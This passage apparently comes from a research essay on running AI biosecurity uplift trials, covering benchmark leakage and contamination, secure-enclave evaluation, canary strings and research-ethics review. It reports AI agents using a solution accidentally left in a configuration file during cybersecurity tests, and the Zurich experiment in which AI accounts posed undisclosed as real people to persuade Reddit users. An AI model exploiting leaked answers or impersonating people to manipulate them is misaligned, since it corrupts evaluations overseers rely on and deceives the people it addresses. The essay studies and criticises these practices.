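|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.2 | 0.4% |
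| 5% | 40% | 5.9 | 1.8% |
| 20% | 89% | 21.6 | 6.7% |

If 120 people had each seen one question, the average loss would be the same, but at a 5% risk per person, at least one leak would be almost certain. With ten people, a leak is less likely but would expose more questions.

Even a small leak could affect scores. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the test, give or take 0.3 points. If a model of that ability memorised the correct answers to one participant's 12 questions, it would score 53.8%. If it memorised the answers to all 60, it would score 60.9%, which would look like a big improvement.

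Participants never had the correct answers, and they got most of the questions wrong even with AI, so a model trained on their leaked notes would mostly learn mistakes. People who know the answers are a bigger threat to the scores, and they outnumber the participants. The test's developers worked with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

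### Memory, files and notes

Psychologists have long had trouble with crosstalk, in which participants tell future participants what a study involves. Estimates of how many participants do this range from under 10% to 78%. *The Prevalence and Prevention of Crosstalk* (2014) reports that it occurred at all five universities studied, and that measures taken in the laboratory reduced it. Crosstalk also happens online, and in *Participant Crosstalk*, Edlund, Lange and colleagues studied three forums where Mechanical Turk workers discuss studies.

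The participants in Zhang's trial had more reason to keep quiet than students who gossip about a psychology experiment usually do. They agreed not to share the questions outside the study, and most of those on the written tasks were in-person staff who presumably wanted to keep their jobs. A film graduate is also unlikely to remember a virology question word for word. The agreement was probably enough to prevent most deliberate sharing, though the paper doesn't describe any check on whether people kept to it.

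A test question can leak more easily from a file than from a participant's memory. Participants worked from a PDF of the question, wrote notes in a new Google Doc and uploaded a PDF of the notes at the end, along with any Deep Research reports. Any of these files could contain the text of a question, and someone could forward one by mistake or leave a copy in a downloads folder.

Researchers could display questions in a browser instead of handing out PDFs. They could also provide laptops and accounts with downloading switched off, then close the accounts when the trial ends. Participants could still photograph the screen, so a supervisor would have to collect their phones.

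Zhang's team kept the answers to the private tests from the staff who collected the data. This takes almost no effort, and it prevents those staff from leaking an answer or letting one slip while helping a participant.

### Search engines and model providers

Participants also reveal test questions when they type them into AI models or search engines. In Zhang's trial, someone who compared different models' answers could send the same question to several companies. Participants used Deep Research, which also searches the web, on 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI. Anyone working without AI who pasted part of a question into a search engine also revealed that part to the search company.

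The paper's section on confidentiality covers what participants agreed to, but not what the companies receiving their prompts could keep. The usual safeguard is zero retention, where a provider promises not to store prompts. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate computer screens, withholds its private questions from any provider that cannot adequately guarantee that it will not keep them or will restrict their use. A biology trial with the same rule might have to drop a popular model, which would make the AI arm less realistic.

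Routine testing exposes far more questions than the trial did. When SecureBio tests a company's model on the company's own servers, it sends the full set of questions. It ran the virology test on GPT-5.5 at least ten times. Restricting ten novices while sending all 322 questions to every major developer makes sense only if the developers' promises are more reliable than the novices'.

Trask and colleagues argue that contracts and zero-retention systems still depend on trust, and that questions could slip into training data by accident. They propose running tests in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its owner cannot look into. It works in four steps:

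1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of all the software in the enclave.
2. The model's owner and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches software they trust. Most of that software is open source, so they can rebuild it themselves and compare.
3. The owner sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. The chip also encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, with a key that it destroys when the enclave stops.
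4. The evaluator receives only overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

The team tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the non-profit MLCommons. They estimated that the method required less than 5% extra computing. An earlier trial with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of data.

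An enclave still requires some trust, because its guarantee fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against the user. In the Gemini test, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators' protection from Google depended on the chip manufacturers. Using the enclave was still much better than sending Google the questions in plain text.

Enclaves are better suited to testing a model on its own than to uplift trials. A trial could let participants chat with a model inside an enclave, but the participants would still see the questions. A tool like Deep Research could not search the web without sending some information out of the enclave. Every developer whose model the trial used would also have to cooperate.

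### Questions participants found online

Zhang and colleagues report only one failure of secrecy. Two of their test sets, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, were already public before the trial, and a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and collected more on the other tests. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, and they asked participants not to look at the answers.

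The researchers are confident that participants did not look up answers, because hourly staff gained nothing by cheating. But looking up an answer is more tempting than opening a banned chatbot. Participants could also come across an answer by accident, because they were supposed to search the web. The study's query log would not have recorded an ordinary web search.

Zhang's team gave each test a code name to discourage cheating. This stopped people from searching for "LAB-Bench answers", but they could still search for a sentence from a question. The team could have searched for all 46 questions from the two public sets beforehand and dropped any that turned up. That might have taken a day or two, and they would not have had to end one test early.

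CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, distinguishes between finding a solution during a test and having seen it in training. In CAISI's tests on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, AI agents found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. A model can find a solution this way even if the test is newer than the model. Testers can fix such a leak by deleting the file, but this doesn't help if the model has already learned the solution in training.

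### Marker strings and held-back questions

A marker string, or canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that a test's owner puts in the test files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on one of those files.

Marking a test question with a unique string helps keep it out of training data only if the developer filters its data for the string and the string stays with the question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists decontamination, the removal of test material, as a step in preparing data for two stages of training. But a participant who copies a question into a chatbot or describes it on a forum is unlikely to include the string.

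A marker string also gives no protection to material that was public before the test existed. EVMbench, released in February 2026, tests whether AI can find security flaws in programs that run on a blockchain. Its 120 flaws come mostly from public audits in 2024 and 2025. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) points out that leading models with training data running to mid-2025 or later had probably been trained on the audit reports. Adding a marker string and switching off web access during the test could not reverse that training. The virology test is less affected because it includes original photographs and micrographs.

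Owners can also hold back some questions from everyone outside. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the held-back ones, it may have seen the shared ones. SecureBio regularly makes this comparison, but the method can catch only large leaks. Suppose an owner holds back 100 questions, shares 322 of equal difficulty, and tests a model that gets about half right. Chance could easily produce a gap of up to 11 points. Memorising 60 of the shared questions would raise the score on that set by only about nine points. The owner could detect smaller leaks by checking whether the gap is wider than it was for older models.

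Held-back questions also stop being secret from a company once their owner runs them on the company's servers. An enclave would be especially useful for these questions.

### Who can see the questions now

| Test set | Content | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions on practical virology | Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with high-concern pathogens | Not public |
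| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | Not public |
| World Class Biology | 96 questions on rare expert knowledge | Not public |
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | About 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats | Developers planned release after a review of information hazards |
| LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam | Biology research tasks; expert questions in many fields | Public |

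The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* gives the access rules for the virology and bacterial sets. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes the three tests between them as non-public.

When SecureBio runs private tests for developers, it does not give them the solutions or scoring information. Its contracts forbid companies from training on any part of its tests, and it checks whether tasks have leaked onto the internet. It may also change or refuse an evaluation if it thinks the protections against harmful use are too weak. SecureBio says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a company broke the contract. That is the right goal for the most sensitive questions, because penalizing a company after a breach can't make the information secret again.

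SecureBio publishes models' scores even though it restricts access to the questions. Its public dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years. Readers can see how fast models are improving, but they largely have to trust that the questions are good.

### Secrecy can hide bad questions

Experts' low scores on the virology test may mean that the questions are very hard or that some of the official answers are wrong. Readers who can't see the questions and answers can't tell which. Widespread errors are less likely because 57 virologists contributed to the test, but those virologists are not independent of it.

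Outsiders have found weaknesses in tests that are easier to inspect. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticises a part of LAB-Bench in which models must spot errors the designers added to published protocols. The added errors may not resemble those people make in practice, and a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Epoch thinks the virology test is more relevant because it targets practical know-how that textbooks leave out.

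In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask for one sample question and a description of quality control. A sample question shows readers what the test is like, but the test's owner will naturally choose a good one.

Independent specialists could instead review a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If 10% of the questions were flawed, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. SecureBio could start with the 60 questions from Zhang's trial, since ten novices and several AI companies may already have seen them. If the trial had picked those 60 at random and reviewers found no flaws in them, fewer than about 5% of the test's questions would probably be flawed. The owner could later publish any retired questions that contain nothing hazardous.

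Controlled review would give outsiders most of the benefit of seeing the questions at little extra risk. Full publication makes sense for a test of general biology, whose owner can write new questions as old ones leak. For a test on dangerous pathogens, the possible harm is greater and replacements are harder to write, so controlled review is the better choice.

### Would promises hold?

SecureBio could check for leaks from Zhang's trial without recruiting anyone. It would compare the scores of models trained before and after the trial, on both the 60 questions the trial used and the 262 it didn't. Developers and experts may have seen questions from both groups, so a rise in scores on the 60 alone would suggest that the leak came from the trial. If a later model had memorised all 60 answers, its scores on the two groups would differ by nearly 50 points. The comparison would probably miss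 a leak by one participant, because 12 memorised answers would add only about ten points on the 60 questions, and chance alone could produce a gap of 14.

For new trials, researchers could give each participant a slightly different wording of every question. If the text later appeared online, they could tell from the wording whose copy it was. Telling participants this beforehand would discourage leaks. The method would not identify someone who described a question in their own words.

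An experiment could also show whether a formal ban makes any difference. *Do mturkers collude in interactive online experiments?* describes a useful model, in which researchers told some online workers that communication was strictly prohibited, told others that it was allowed, and said nothing about it to the rest. A trial could have some of its first participants sign a confidentiality agreement and simply ask the others to keep the test secret, then give each person a harmless puzzle with a different answer. Later participants would try the same puzzle and report any answer they had already heard, which would identify the person who had talked. If 10% of people talked after a simple request and 2% after signing, the experiment would need about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would count only leaks that reached other participants, but those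 are probably the most common kind.

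## Consent, privacy and what ethics review covers

Uplift researchers ask participants to keep secrets, follow rules and try hard. Participants need to know what they are agreeing to, and someone outside the research team, normally an institutional review board (IRB), should check that the terms are fair. People disagree about whether an ordinary IRB looks at the right things, and whether any board reviews the trials that AI companies run themselves.

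### When US law requires review

The Common Rule, a policy that many federal agencies share, is the main set of US rules for research on people. It covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates (Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2021). It was still in force in June 2026, with the same section headings (eCFR, *Basic HHS Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects*, 2026).

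Whether the rule applies to a study depends on the study's tie to the government, not its level of risk. A company that pays people to plan a biological attack with its own model may need no federal approval, while a university team with a federal grant needs it for much less risky work. Separate rules from the Food and Drug Administration cover privately funded trials of drugs and medical devices, but would not normally cover a trial of a general chatbot.

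An uplift trial could escape full review in several ways:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| No federal money or regulation | A company pays for a trial of its own model |
| Not "research" as the rule defines it | A company wants only to decide on a release, not to add to "generalizable knowledge" |
| National security work | An agency runs the trial as part of an authorised security operation |
| Exempt category | Adults do a short, harmless task on a computer |

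A company that published its trial as a scientific paper would struggle to use the second reason. The exemption for short tasks is also narrow. The task must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a lasting effect, and researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. A 90-minute quiz might qualify, but an eight-week laboratory study would not. Interviews are easier to exempt, and RAND's board exempted the interview study by Paskov and colleagues.

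A study outside the Common Rule may still undergo ethics review. The rule leaves state laws in force, and Maryland applies the federal standards to research regardless of who funds it. Many universities review all their research on people, though not always to the federal standard. For example, the University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations* (2026) lets its review board adapt the federal criteria for minimal-risk studies that have no federal connection.

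Private organisations can also hire a commercial board. Active Site used Advarra, which approved the protocol and every later change to it. The funders that Hong and colleagues list are all private, so federal law may not have required the review.

Other AI research has a poor record of reporting such approval. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) examined seven papers on hats, clothes and glasses designed to fool person-detection or face-recognition systems. None discussed consent procedures or formal approval, and only one discussed possible harm to participants. Some researchers may have tested the items on themselves or their friends and not thought of anyone as a participant. Albert and colleagues say that US researchers are legally required to consult an IRB, but the Common Rule doesn't cover all of them. Their criticism doesn't depend on that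 claim, because people need to know what will happen to their photographs regardless of who funds the work.

Nobody outside the companies can say how many of their uplift trials an independent board has reviewed. Paskov and colleagues interviewed few people from companies, and they think this was because of limits on disclosure rather than a lack of interest.

### What a board has to leave out

An IRB has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are non-scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. It can demand changes to a study, reject it, or suspend it if problems arise. Before approving a study, it must find that the risks to participants are as low as sound design allows and reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

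Under the Common Rule, a board should also not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A board can therefore approve an uplift trial partly because the answer matters to society, but it should not weigh the risk that an attacker will use the published results.

There are good reasons for this limit. Without it, a board could block a study of drug laws because its members disliked what the findings might lead to. Most boards also know little about bioterrorism. But the limit means that IRB approval is not evidence that anyone has thought about misuse.

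The rule addresses risks to people outside the study mainly after something has gone wrong. Its criteria for approval mention only risks "to subjects", but once research is under way, the institution must have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that involve risks "to subjects or others". An institution's officials can still stop a study that its IRB has approved, so a university or company can weigh the danger of misuse itself.

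### UK and EU rules

Neither the UK nor the EU has one law that requires ethics review for all research on people. UK law requires it for drug trials and some other health research, while universities and funders require it for most of the rest. EU law requires it for drug trials, and the EU checks the ethics of projects it funds, but national laws vary. A company that pays for its own chatbot trial might not be required to get ethics review, much as in the United States.

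Data protection law, by contrast, applies regardless of who funds the study. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the UK's similar version, participants have the right to ask to see the data a company holds on them. They keep that right if the company replaces their names with codes, as long as it still has the key. Participants in London or Paris therefore have more control over their chat logs than most Americans do, but these laws don't require anyone to check whether a laboratory task is safe or whether staff felt able to refuse it.

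### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An ethics committee reviewed the best-known recent case of AI research without consent. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the study on Reddit from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). They chose r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The Decoder reports that the researchers used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments there without disclosing that the accounts were AI.

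Some accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers falsely told the AI that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", iAfrica reports. The forum's volunteer moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended.

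The Zurich team measured how AI affects people, whereas an uplift trial measures what people can do with AI. Both kinds of study record how people behave around AI, so both raise the question of whether those people agreed to be studied.

A university spokeswoman told the Washington Post that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the larger project on using AI to reduce political polarisation (Ho, 2025). The Reddit experiment was one of the project's four studies. The university has said that the committee's opinions are only recommendations, though some reports call the review approval, and that the committee had advised the team to follow the platform's rules. The researchers admitted breaking those rules and argued that the topic was important enough to justify it.

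The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed. They also wrote that no user had raised the suspicion that AI was involved, a result that would have meant nothing if they had announced the bots.

But researchers can get consent to deception. The Common Rule's exemption for brief tasks allows deception if people agree beforehand that they may be misled. The Zurich team could have recruited forum users willing to spend several months debating strangers, some of whom might be AI. These users would have been more suspicious than usual, but equally so of AI and human comments, so comparing the two would still have been useful.

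US boards can waive consent, but normally only when the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably be done otherwise. The rule compares minimal risk with the risks of daily life, which include meeting liars on Reddit, but that is a weak defence of researchers who wrote the lies themselves, especially on a subject such as rape. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the claim of low risk and called the experiment one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that people who take part in research are providing a service and must be told about even low risks.

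Because the researchers had broken the rules, Reddit also issued "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, and the team decided not to publish. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the experiment plainly unethical but still want researchers to run open experiments on such platforms. An ethics committee that can only advise gives participants little protection from researchers who are convinced that their question is important enough.

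### Explaining a sensitive purpose

Uplift researchers may be tempted to hide what a study is for. The Common Rule requires them to explain its purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks, and to tell people whatever else a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part.

A reasonable person would want to know that a study is about weapons. Some people would refuse to help with it, and others would not want it on their record. A consent form could explain, without helping an attacker, that the study tests whether AI helps beginners learn skills that could be misused, that the materials are harmless, and that the researchers will record everything on the study's devices. Participants don't need to know which laboratory step is the hardest or which virus the task imitates.

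The participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues evidently knew the general subject, because after each task the researchers asked those with access to AI about the models' strengths and weaknesses "specifically for these biosecurity tasks".

Knowing a study's purpose could change how participants behave. For example, someone who dislikes AI companies might be glad to show that a model is dangerous. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving both arms the same explanation and not mentioning the result they expect.

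### Whether staff can refuse, and what leaving costs

Most of the people who did Zhang's written tasks were in-person staff on hourly pay. The ten novices in the Los Alamos pilot worked for the laboratory that ran it. The Common Rule does not forbid recruiting employees, but it requires researchers to minimise "coercion or undue influence", and an employee may reasonably worry about saying no to a manager.

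The pay adds to the pressure to take part. If Zhang's ten participants shared the written tasks equally and used all the time allowed, each worked about 82 hours and earned nearly $2,300. Someone who declined and got no other work would have lost that income. To let people decline without penalty, an employer would have to offer other work at the same rate, have an outsider do the recruiting, and keep managers from learning who had declined. Zhang and colleagues' appendix on ethics describes none of these steps and names no review board, though they may have taken such steps without reporting them.

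Active Site recruited from the public, so its participants had no existing job to protect. Those who left early kept the wages they had earned but lost the completion bonus. The Common Rule permits this because it protects only benefits to which a person is already entitled.

A small bonus for finishing the trial is a thank-you, but a large one could keep someone in the study who badly wants to stop. Researchers could pay the bonus in instalments. If a $390 bonus came as $10 for each of 39 sessions, someone who left after 30 would keep $300. But more people might then leave, and dropouts weaken a trial.

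### Secrecy agreements and complaints

Zhang's participants promised to keep the test questions secret, which could make it hard for them to complain. Someone who found a task upsetting or thought it was dangerous might have to describe it to explain why.

In research the Common Rule covers, a consent form can't ask people to give up legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence. It must also tell them whom to contact about their rights or an injury. These protections do little for participants who believe a separate employment contract forbids them to talk. Trials outside the rule may not offer these protections.

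A better-drafted agreement would solve most of this. It could list what is secret, such as the questions, the answers and any hazardous model output. It could also state that participants may discuss pay, injuries and distress, and may speak to a doctor, lawyer, regulator or review board. The researchers should also clear at least one independent contact to see the questions, so that a participant can make a full complaint without breaching confidentiality.

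### What the logs reveal

Active Site kept participants' chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks. It also ran Veriato, a monitoring program, and a browser extension that tracks time spent on websites. Together, the two tools recorded which documents participants worked on.

The ban on email and messaging and the use of the study's own devices kept much of participants' private lives out of these records. A remote trial that installed the same software on people's own computers could easily record bank details and medical searches.

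Zhang's team instead told participants not to put personally identifiable information in their notes. That probably kept out most names and addresses, but people identify themselves in other ways. After every task, participants had to write at least a paragraph about where they got stuck and how they tried to get past it. The ten people on the written tasks made about 39 attempts each, so each left a long sample of their writing. One person in the study mentioned past laboratory work. A document can also carry the name of the account that created it, and the time of an entry can show who was in the office. The instruction didn't cover prompts, and people tell chatbots a good deal about themselves.

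Logs from an uplift study can harm participants even when they contain nothing private. A transcript in which someone asks an unfiltered model for help with a virus looks terrible out of context, and an employer or border official might not believe that it came from a study. One ground for exempting simple tests from the Common Rule is that disclosure would not expose participants to legal trouble or hurt their job prospects, but a team with transcripts like these should not rely on that ground.

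Deleting all data when a study ends would protect participants but waste valuable evidence. The reanalysis of Active Site's DNA assembly task, for example, relied on saved transcripts and notebooks. Under the Common Rule, a consent form must state whether researchers may remove the names from identifiable data and reuse it. Uplift teams should also tell participants whether AI companies will get the transcripts, since some might be happy to help scientists but not to improve a product.

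### Identifying someone from a degree

Zhang and colleagues published the educational background of each of the ten people who did the written tasks. No two entries are the same, and one is a master's degree with a very unusual specialism. The list contains no names, but an outsider could try to match it to people in three steps:

1. The paper names the organisations that ran the study and describes most of these participants as in-person staff, which narrows the search.
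2. Professional networking sites show where people worked, when, and what they studied.
3. The outsider looks for a person with the right employer, dates and degree.

How easily an outsider can identify a participant from their degree depends on how rare the degree is. Suppose 500 people could have taken part. If 3% of them have a bachelor's degree in English, as the participant does, the outsider is left with 15 candidates. If the participant has a specialism shared by only one person in 10,000, there is about a 95% chance that nobody else among the 500 has it, so a single match is almost certainly the participant.

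The list doesn't connect degrees to scores, so matching a person to a degree would reveal only that they took part. Even that could be unwelcome, because these ten people saw test questions that SecureBio keeps private, and anyone who wanted the questions would know whom to approach. The risk would grow if researchers released individual results with the degrees attached, or quoted someone's reflections next to their background.

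Broader categories would have protected the ten participants better, such as five who had studied arts, languages or communications, three who had studied psychology or social science, and two who had studied computing. But these categories would have hidden that one participant was studying neuroscience and another had a degree partly in kinesiology, the study of human movement, which is useful to know because both subjects involve some biology. The researchers could have added that two of the ten had studied a subject related to biology without saying which.

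### Teaching dangerous skills

People outside a trial are not asked for consent, although they would suffer if a participant misused skills learned in it. In the Active Site trial, 95 of the 153 participants learned to keep human cells growing and about 23 produced a virus. The virus was harmless, but some of the same skills would help someone make a dangerous one.

The team limited what participants could learn and take away. The virus was a modified adeno-associated virus, which does not cause disease. The bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the human cells had tested negative for human pathogens. Participants made the virus from DNA that the staff supplied, not from DNA they had assembled themselves, so they never used the product of one task in another. They did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, so they got no practice in two things a real attacker would need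 to do. Everyone had to complete biosafety training, online and in person, or leave the study. Both a biosafety committee and the IRB were involved.

The remaining risk seems small. Universities teach these techniques to many biology students every year, and half the participants were already studying biological subjects. Participants in the AI arm had access to models with the safety filters switched off, which most students don't have, but only during sessions and with the software recording what they did.

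The published entry criteria did not include a check for bad intentions, and adding one would probably do little good. If one applicant in 100,000 were dangerous, a group of 153 would have about a 0.15% chance of including one. A screening test that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless people would exclude about eight of the 153. Screening would make more sense for a trial with experts, or one that taught a skill people can't learn on an ordinary course.

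### Funders on the advisory board

Active Site asked an advisory board to consider the question that an IRB has to leave out. The board also advised on the trial's design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues name ten members, including two who represented funders, one from the Frontier Model Forum and one from Sentinel Bio.

This is a conflict of interest because the trial tested models from some of the companies behind the Forum. According to the paper, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also helped with the study's design and operation. The null result was convenient for these companies, and readers can't know whether the board would have treated an alarming result the same way.

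Several facts count in the team's favour. It disclosed the funders' seats on the board, and two members out of ten can't carry a majority vote. The team also registered the trial before it began, so withholding the result would have been noticeable. Funders who specialise in biosecurity may also know more about the danger of a particular detail than an independent professor. But the paper doesn't explain how the board reached decisions, and if decisions had to be unanimous, each funder had a veto.

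The Common Rule handles this problem sensibly by letting an IRB member with a conflicting interest give the board information but not otherwise take part in the review. Active Site could have let the two representatives give their advice and then leave before the decision, and it would still have had all of their expertise.

### Further review, and what would justify it

AI companies could send every uplift trial to an outside IRB, even when the law doesn't require it, and name the board in their reports. Hong and colleagues give the board's name and the approval number in one line. An outside board is better than one the company sets up itself. Albert and colleagues describe Facebook's internal IRB and Google's advisory council as failures.

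Companies that have only days or weeks to test a new model could ask a board to approve a standard set of tasks in advance, then use those tasks for one model after another. Under the Common Rule, a single experienced board member can approve minor changes to a study that the board has already approved. Switching to a slightly better model would probably count as a minor change, but if the new model might teach participants something much more dangerous, the study should go back to the full board.

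A second group of reviewers, with different knowledge, should assess the risk of misuse. Stanford University already has a separate review for some AI grants. Researchers must describe their project's risks to society, and how they will reduce them, before they get the money. For uplift trials, the reviewers would need to understand the weapon and have the power to change the tasks. Such a review would be excessive for a study of office software.

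Better evidence would strengthen the case for making any of this compulsory. Companies could start by reporting how many of their past trials an outside board had reviewed. If nearly all had been reviewed, the gap in the law would matter much less. To test the value of a misuse review, researchers could give the same 30 trial plans to an ordinary IRB and to a specialist panel. If the panel found no serious danger that the IRB had missed, an IRB would probably miss such dangers in fewer than 10% of similar plans.

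Privacy is easier to test. With participants' permission, a team could remove the names from 50 people's logs as usual, then hire investigators to try to identify them. If they identified nobody, the true identification rate for that method would probably be below 6%. If they identified even a few, telling people to leave out personal details would clearly not be enough.

An employer could also test whether its staff feel free to refuse by inviting a random half through their manager and the other half through an outsider who keeps their answers private. If 95% agreed when the manager asked and 80% when the outsider did, about 75 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.
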